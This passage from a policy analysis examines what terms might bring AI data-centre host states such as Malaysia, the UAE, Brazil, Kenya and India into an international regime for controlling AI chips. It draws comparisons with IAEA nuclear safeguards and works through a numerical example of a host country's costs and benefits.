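Private ownership is a more serious obstacle to a similar bargain over AI chips. The UAE's nuclear company is state-owned, so the government that promised restraint also owned the reactors and sold their electricity. A country that hosts AI data centres often owns neither the chips nor the models, so it would gain less than the UAE did and would have to make its promise on behalf of foreign tenants. The comparison is closest for state-backed operators such as Saudi Arabia's Humain.

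Finally, nuclear inspectors know how much material matters. The IAEA works with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Physics fixes the approximate amount, and governments have agreed on it for decades. Proposed limits on AI training, by contrast, range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundredfold difference. Training also gets cheaper each year, so any agreed limit would soon be out of date. Hatz's sources add that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to persuade governments that the danger is real.

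The IAEA also uses the significant quantity to decide how often to inspect. It aims to detect the loss of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, because a state could turn either into a weapon in weeks. Monthly visits would be far too infrequent for a data centre like Armenia's, which could exceed the lowest proposed training limit within a day. Inspectors would need continuous access or limits built into the hardware, and host governments are likely to resist both more than they resisted the Additional Protocol.

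## What terms would bring host states in?

Host governments that would refuse continuous inspection on principle may accept it in return for benefits, and how much they ask for depends on what they can get without signing anything. Researchers have written much more about inspectors and training limits than about what host governments would want in return. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found three kinds of incentive for joining: a joint research project, a share of AI's benefits, and trade. They consider the last two the most promising. Trager and colleagues cite a study finding that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. For a host state, the most important trade is in chips.

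### The host's choice as an inequality

A government gains by joining a regime if:

compute inside + payments − inspection costs − lost customers > compute outside

"Compute" here means the taxes, wages, local contracts and profit on electricity that the country keeps each year from data centres on its territory, excluding what foreign owners earn. Payments include training and subsidised computing as well as money. Lost customers are tenants that the regime bars and operators cannot replace.

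In an imaginary host country loosely modelled on Malaysia, operators have planned 2,000 MW of AI data centres. The country keeps $500,000 a year per megawatt, less than 4 percent of what it costs to own and run a megawatt filled with chips. Half the capacity was meant for Chinese tenants. That share is based on *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), which reports a former manager of a Malaysian project's guess that operators may have reserved for Chinese clients half of the power they contracted. The other figures are assumptions.

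If the host joins, suppliers license chips for all 2,000 MW, worth $1,000 million a year to the country. The regime bars the Chinese tenants, and operators find others for half of the space, so 500 MW stand empty and the country loses $250 million. Inspections cost $30 million and the regime pays $20 million towards them:

1,000 + 20 − 30 − 250 = $740 million a year

Whether that is enough depends on what the country could get without joining. The second row of the table assumes that American companies keep bringing in chips without a licence and that a few other operators get licences. The third row adds a Chinese supplier, whose chips do less computing per megawatt and so earn the country only $350,000 per megawatt each year. It also assumes that members are not allowed to install these chips.

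| Outside option | Capacity outside | Worth outside | Worth inside | Does the host join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier states refuse most chips to non-members | 400 MW | $200 million | $740 million | Yes |
| The US rules of November 2026 continue | 1,200 MW | $600 million | $740 million | Yes |
| The same, plus 800 MW of Chinese chips | 2,000 MW | $880 million | $740 million | No |

All three answers would stay the same if the country kept twice as much per megawatt. The second supplier changes the answer once it can provide enough chips to use 400 MW. Huawei's 384-chip system draws about 560 kW, so 400 MW could power roughly 240,000 of its chips, including cooling. That is more than Huawei's estimated output for 2025, so for now few hosts could get that many.

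Supplier states could win back the host in the third row either by raising the payment from $20 million to more than $160 million a year, or by helping operators replace 780 MW of the barred tenants' 1,000 MW instead of the 500 MW assumed in the example. The second option is probably cheaper, because the new tenants would pay for the capacity they use.

Supplier states could also make the outside option worse, as in the first row. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) warns that leading AI states could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to ease the restriction in exchange for a deal that mostly protects their lead. The November rule has taken the first of these steps against five countries. Washington gives up little by doing this, but it also gives those countries a reason to look for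 the supplier in the third row.

### Chips that keep arriving

A government that builds a power station for data centres needs to know how many chips it can import in 2030, and no supplier state has promised that. The Diffusion Rule set quantities for three years. The UAE's licence-free access has no ceiling, but BIS can withdraw it. A regime could instead publish a delivery schedule. Filling 2,000 MW of data centres takes about 870,000 GB200 modules, and replacing them every four years takes about 54,000 a quarter. The supplier risks equipping a government that later turns against it. Quarterly deliveries limit the damage because the supplier can stop the next one, but the chips already installed keep running.

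The nuclear regime offers its members a backup fuel supply, but the chip proposals include no equivalent. In 2017 the IAEA opened a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, where a member that complies with its safeguards can buy fuel if its normal supply fails. Stored chips would soon be obsolete, so a chip reserve would have to be a working data centre in a country that all sides trust, with capacity set aside for members whose supplier had cut them off. Dennis and colleagues suggest that states pool computing, much as European governments pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN. Such a pool could also serve as the reserve, though no government has offered to pay for one.

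Protection against a unilateral shut-off is a separate term, because a host can have all its chips and still lose the use of them. An American cloud company can close a Thai hospital's account on Washington's orders. Under this term, no single government could stop machines that are already running until a panel that includes host states had reviewed the case. The only exception would be a short shut-off aimed at a named customer. The supplier would be slower to act in an emergency, which matters if a dangerous training run takes only days. An exception for large training runs would reduce that risk without affecting the hospital. Washington has offered nothing like this, and the draft superintelligence agreement would let its technical body order chips off.

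New deliveries need less protection. Suppliers could suspend them at once while the regime examined a complaint, much as governments can suspend flights. Trager and colleagues describe how Britain acted alone in 2015 to stop flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el Sheikh after a Russian airliner crashed in the Sinai, while the international aviation organisation remained free to investigate and propose fixes.

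### Local computing, money and skills

A host can ask for part of each data centre to be reserved for its own companies and universities. Under Brazil's Redata scheme, the share is 10 percent, and the UAE's preliminary understanding with Washington reportedly gave G42 a fifth of the chips. Ten percent of a 100 MW site is about 4,300 GB200s, far more than most developing countries have in total.

The reserved share is also large enough to matter for a control regime. Each module has two processors, so even if they were no faster than H100s, the share could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under five days at DeepSeek's pace. Local users would therefore need the same checks as foreign tenants. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between renting out raw machines, which suits skilled developers, and renting out a platform with ready-made tools. A platform would serve most ministries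 and start-ups and is much harder to misuse, but it would be too restrictive for a university that wants to train its own language model.

Money and training are the least risky things for suppliers to offer, and they have already offered some. Dennis and colleagues mention an American partnership that pledged $100 million for AI access and skills across developing countries, and an innovation laboratory in Nairobi that Microsoft and G42 included in their $1 billion plan for Kenya. The American pledge covers all the recipients, yet it is less than the one host in the third row of the example would want every year.

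Larger schemes exist only as proposals. Under a "windfall clause", AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. Governments could also set up a global fund that owned shares in AI companies and distributed the dividends. Both would pay hosts only if the AI industry became extremely profitable, whereas a host would have to accept inspections from the first day. Ordinary aid would come sooner, but only five of 31 rich donor countries met the UN's aid target in 2023.

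*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points to the Nagoya Protocol as a precedent for making payment part of a deal. Under the protocol, a country can ask companies that use its plants or microbes to share what they earn. Host states also control access to something companies want. But cheap electricity is available in many countries, while a rare plant may grow in only one, so a host acting alone could not charge much.

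Training is worth less if the trained people leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 count in which only about one in five AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. Training therefore works best alongside the reserved share, which would give local researchers machines to work on. Other proposals would give states access to AI systems but no chips of their own. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a collaborative that would buy or develop AI for people whom companies neglect. That could help a Kenyan clinic but would do little for a Kenyan power company looking for customers.

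### A vote and equal treatment

Hosts could also ask for a say in the rules, which matters because training limits will have to change often. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN finding that 118 countries belonged to none of seven international AI governance initiatives, while only the G7 countries belonged to all seven. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty body that would give some influence over AI development and a share of the benefits to states that would otherwise be left behind, though the body would choose its researchers selectively for security reasons.

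Suppliers fear that hosts would vote to protect each other from penalties. Trager and colleagues list ways to give powerful states more weight, such as permanent seats, votes weighted by GDP, or decisions by consensus. They also describe the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives environmental, social and economic members equal voting power in three chambers. A chip regime could have one chamber for suppliers and one for hosts, and require both to approve any change to a training limit or the terms of supply. Urgent decisions about a single site would need a faster procedure. No supplier state has offered hosts a binding vote. The closest thing to one is the working groups proposed in the San Francisco Declaration.

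Equal treatment with its neighbours would protect a host from losing investors because its rules are stricter. If Malaysia inspects its data centres and Vietnam does not, the next campus may go to Vietnam. The UAE won a weak version of this protection in its nuclear agreement, but no published chip deal includes one. The supplier risks having to extend any concession it makes to one host to the others. Published criteria would limit that risk, because a neighbour could claim the same terms only by accepting the same checks. They would also make it harder for Washington to reward countries for unrelated favours, such as the UAE's help against Iran.

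### Inspections and tenants

A host's tenants will leave if inspectors can read their code, so hosts want inspections that protect secrets, as do suppliers. Trager and colleagues note that states with weaker AI industries might use an inspectorate to learn secrets, as some scholars believe happened at the IAEA. Their certification scheme avoids this by leaving the oversight of companies to national regulators, but a regulator may favour its own country. Scholefield and colleagues prefer inspections by an international body because such inspections would make states less suspicious of each other.

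The two approaches can be combined. The national regulator would see the tenant's files, and international inspectors would count chips, examine the links between them and choose at random which jobs the regulator had to rerun. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) stresses that a treaty body needs different things from chip hardware than a domestic regulator does. A regulator can order a company to hand over its logs, but an inspector also has to convince governments that distrust the regulator.

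A supplier may give up less by allowing data centres more time to replace barred tenants than by making any other concession. The November rule gives existing data centres 90 days, which is far too short to find tenants for hundreds of megawatts. Lenders had reacted even before BIS released the rule. Days earlier, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cited banking executives who said that financing had stopped for about half of the data centres planned in Malaysia.

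Barred tenants could use a longer deadline to finish training a model. Supplier states could therefore let them keep running finished models for, say, 18 months but ban large training runs immediately. Allowing only slow links between small groups of chips could enforce this ban. A supplier that mainly wanted to slow the Chinese AI industry would still object, because running models is valuable too.

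### What a regime would need in return

Hosts would first have to declare their sites. A sensible minimum is to declare every cluster of roughly one megawatt or more, the threshold in the November rule, whoever uses it. Small hosts could face lighter requirements, as they do under nuclear safeguards, but would have to report before chips arrive. The law that Malaysia is considering, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), could support a register of these sites.

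Tenant checks have to identify the company that actually uses the chips. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, one of the Malaysian companies that BIS blacklisted in November, operated Nvidia chips at a Johor data centre on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba. If that is right, a regulator who checked only the name on the lease would have found a Malaysian customer. The host state would have to let regulators consult ownership records, and operators would have to ask their customers whom they were serving.

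From the start, inspectors would need access on short notice, including to undeclared sites. The host would also have to control re-exports. Its customs officers would release a declared chip only when the regime's register showed an approved destination, and owners would have to account for broken or scrapped chips.

Finally, host states would need acceptable terms for leaving. The draft superintelligence agreement would make a departing state ship its chips out or disable them, and few governments would accept that for chips they had paid for. A softer rule would let the state keep its chips, but deliveries would end at once and inspections would continue for as long as the chips ran. Without new deliveries, the state would lose most of its modern computing within about four years. But it could expel the inspectors and train a dangerous model in only weeks or months, so the regime would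 also need all suppliers to promise not to replace the lost deliveries, which is impossible if China is not a member.

### Four kinds of host

| Hosts | What they already have outside a regime | Terms that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar | Money; in the UAE, licence-free chips for approved organisations | Assured supply, protection against shut-off, a vote |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | American-owned sites, licences for others, some Chinese offers | Time to replace tenants, equal treatment; in Brazil, protection against shut-off |
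| Low-income and lower-middle-income countries with spare hydro or geothermal power, such as Kenya and Ethiopia | Chips without a licence for the destination, but few investors | Money and training, reserved capacity, light inspections |
| India | Chips without a licence for the destination, a huge home market | A vote, inspections that protect secrets |

Payments would hardly matter to the Gulf states. At $500,000 a megawatt, the UAE would receive $2.5 billion a year for the full Abu Dhabi campus, but it can already import chips for the campus without joining anything. It would sign only if its access to chips depended on signing. Washington could set that condition in April 2027, when the approvals of G42 and Core42 come up for renewal. BIS could let the companies stay Emirati if they accepted declared sites and outside inspection. In return, the UAE would get a promise, which it lacks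 now, that the next administration could not withdraw its status at will. Saudi Arabia and Qatar still need licences, so assured supply would be worth more to them. The difficulty with Saudi Arabia is inspection, because the state owns Humain.

Malaysia already bears much of the burden of membership. After the blacklisting of Megaspeed and six related companies, Mustaffa reports, the trade ministry had data-centre operators told not to host or serve any of them. The government has no promise of chips in return. In the first nine months of 2026 it approved $30 billion of data-centre and cloud projects, more than a third of all the investment it approved. The United States was the largest foreign investor across the economy with about $15 billion, followed by China and Singapore with roughly $9 billion each. With that much at stake, the government will not choose sides in exchange for a training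 grant, but it might well sign an agreement that gave operators 18 months to find new tenants and applied the same rules to Thailand and Indonesia. A former Malaysian deputy trade minister, quoted by Park, expects the American rule to reduce demand for AI computing across the region, so the neighbours have a similar interest.

Brazil is closer to the third row of the example because of Serpro's negotiations with Huawei. A regime that required members to give up Chinese chips would probably lose Brazil. A regime concerned with dangerous training doesn't need that requirement, and could accept any maker's chips if the host declared them and admitted inspectors. Washington would dislike this because it wants to keep Huawei out, and so would an exporter that wants its customers free of inspection. But Brazil could join without choosing a supplier, and inspections would cover the clusters that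 the United States is least able to control.

Kenya can already import chips without a licence for the destination, so a promise of supply adds little. Its obstacle is finance. If the first 100 MW at Olkaria would be worth $50 million a year to the country but could not open without outside help, a loan guarantee conditional on joining would mean Kenya gained $50 million a year by joining and nothing by staying out. Inspecting the one site might cost $3 million. The regime could send its own monitors, as Trager and colleagues propose, if the country had no qualified regulators. Such hosts may be the cheapest to bring in, and the best time is before their first large data centre opens, while they have no tenants to lose.

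A data centre alone would not give ordinary people much access to AI. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that a month of moderate use of an advanced model cost about $18, or 17 percent of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia, which has abundant hydropower. The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen since then. But only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, so fibre and phone masts may be a better offer to host states than computing power.

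India needs no location licence, subsidises its own GPUs and has enough customers to attract data centres on any terms. It stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it regards as dividing states into permanent classes, and it would see a chip regime run by two or five governments in the same way. Its first demand would therefore be a vote in the regime. There is a precedent in the IAEA, whose statute reserves board seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and India has held one since the agency's early years. A comparable seat for states with large AI industries would suit India but leave Kenya out, so the hosts' chamber would still be necessary. India would also resist inspectors at government and military clusters. The likely compromise is a list of civilian sites that India draws up itself, which would have the same weakness as its nuclear exemption, under which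 India chooses which reactors are inspected.

### Objections to the bargain

Sharing benefits with host states may spread the capability that the regime is supposed to limit. Dennis and colleagues argue that wider access to powerful systems creates more chances of misuse, that more competitors near the frontier may push companies to test less, and that the harm could outweigh the benefits. The risk depends greatly on the terms. Money, fibre and medical software spread almost no dangerous capability, while assured chips and reserved capacity, which most hosts want more, spread a lot. The right comparison, though, is with what happens without a regime. Kenya, Paraguay and India can buy the chips now with few conditions, so a bargain adds inspections to chips they could have anyway. In the five listed countries, a bargain might increase the supply of chips. The objection is stronger there, which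 is a reason to admit inspectors before deliveries grow.

Payments may also reward threats to defect. In the worked example, signing a Huawei contract would alone raise what the host could demand by $140 million a year. Neighbouring countries would notice, and if five hosts asked for the same increase, it would cost $700 million a year. A regime can reduce the incentive to make such threats by refusing to match rival offers and by paying published rates for things it can measure, such as the cost of inspections or each declared megawatt. It would then lose some hosts with good alternatives, but that is probably better than giving every host a reason to seek one. The regime can also help hosts replace tenants, which rewards only those that have actually turned customers away.

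Promises of supply are the hardest term to believe. The Diffusion Rule lasted four months, and the licence exemptions of 2026 rest on rules that BIS can change without asking anyone. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around promised benefits and then loses them may be more vulnerable than before. Suppose the host in the example builds power supply for the 300 MW that membership should add to its business, at $3 million a megawatt financed at 10 percent a year. If the extra chips never come, it has the business of an outsider, the net cost of inspections and $90 million a year of idle power stations:

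600 + 20 − 30 − 90 = $500 million

That is $100 million less than it would have had by staying out, so joining is worthwhile only if the host puts the chance of a broken promise below about 58 percent. If the supplier had to pay for the idle power stations, a broken promise would lose the host just $10 million, and it could sensibly join even if it put the chance of one at 90 percent.

A deposit held by a third party could provide that cover. Supplier states could also guarantee supply in domestic law, just as Trager and colleagues would have members do with trade bans. A certified host would then receive licences automatically unless the regime had found a breach. Congress could still repeal such a law, but this would require a public vote and take longer than the press release BIS used to abandon its last set of promises.
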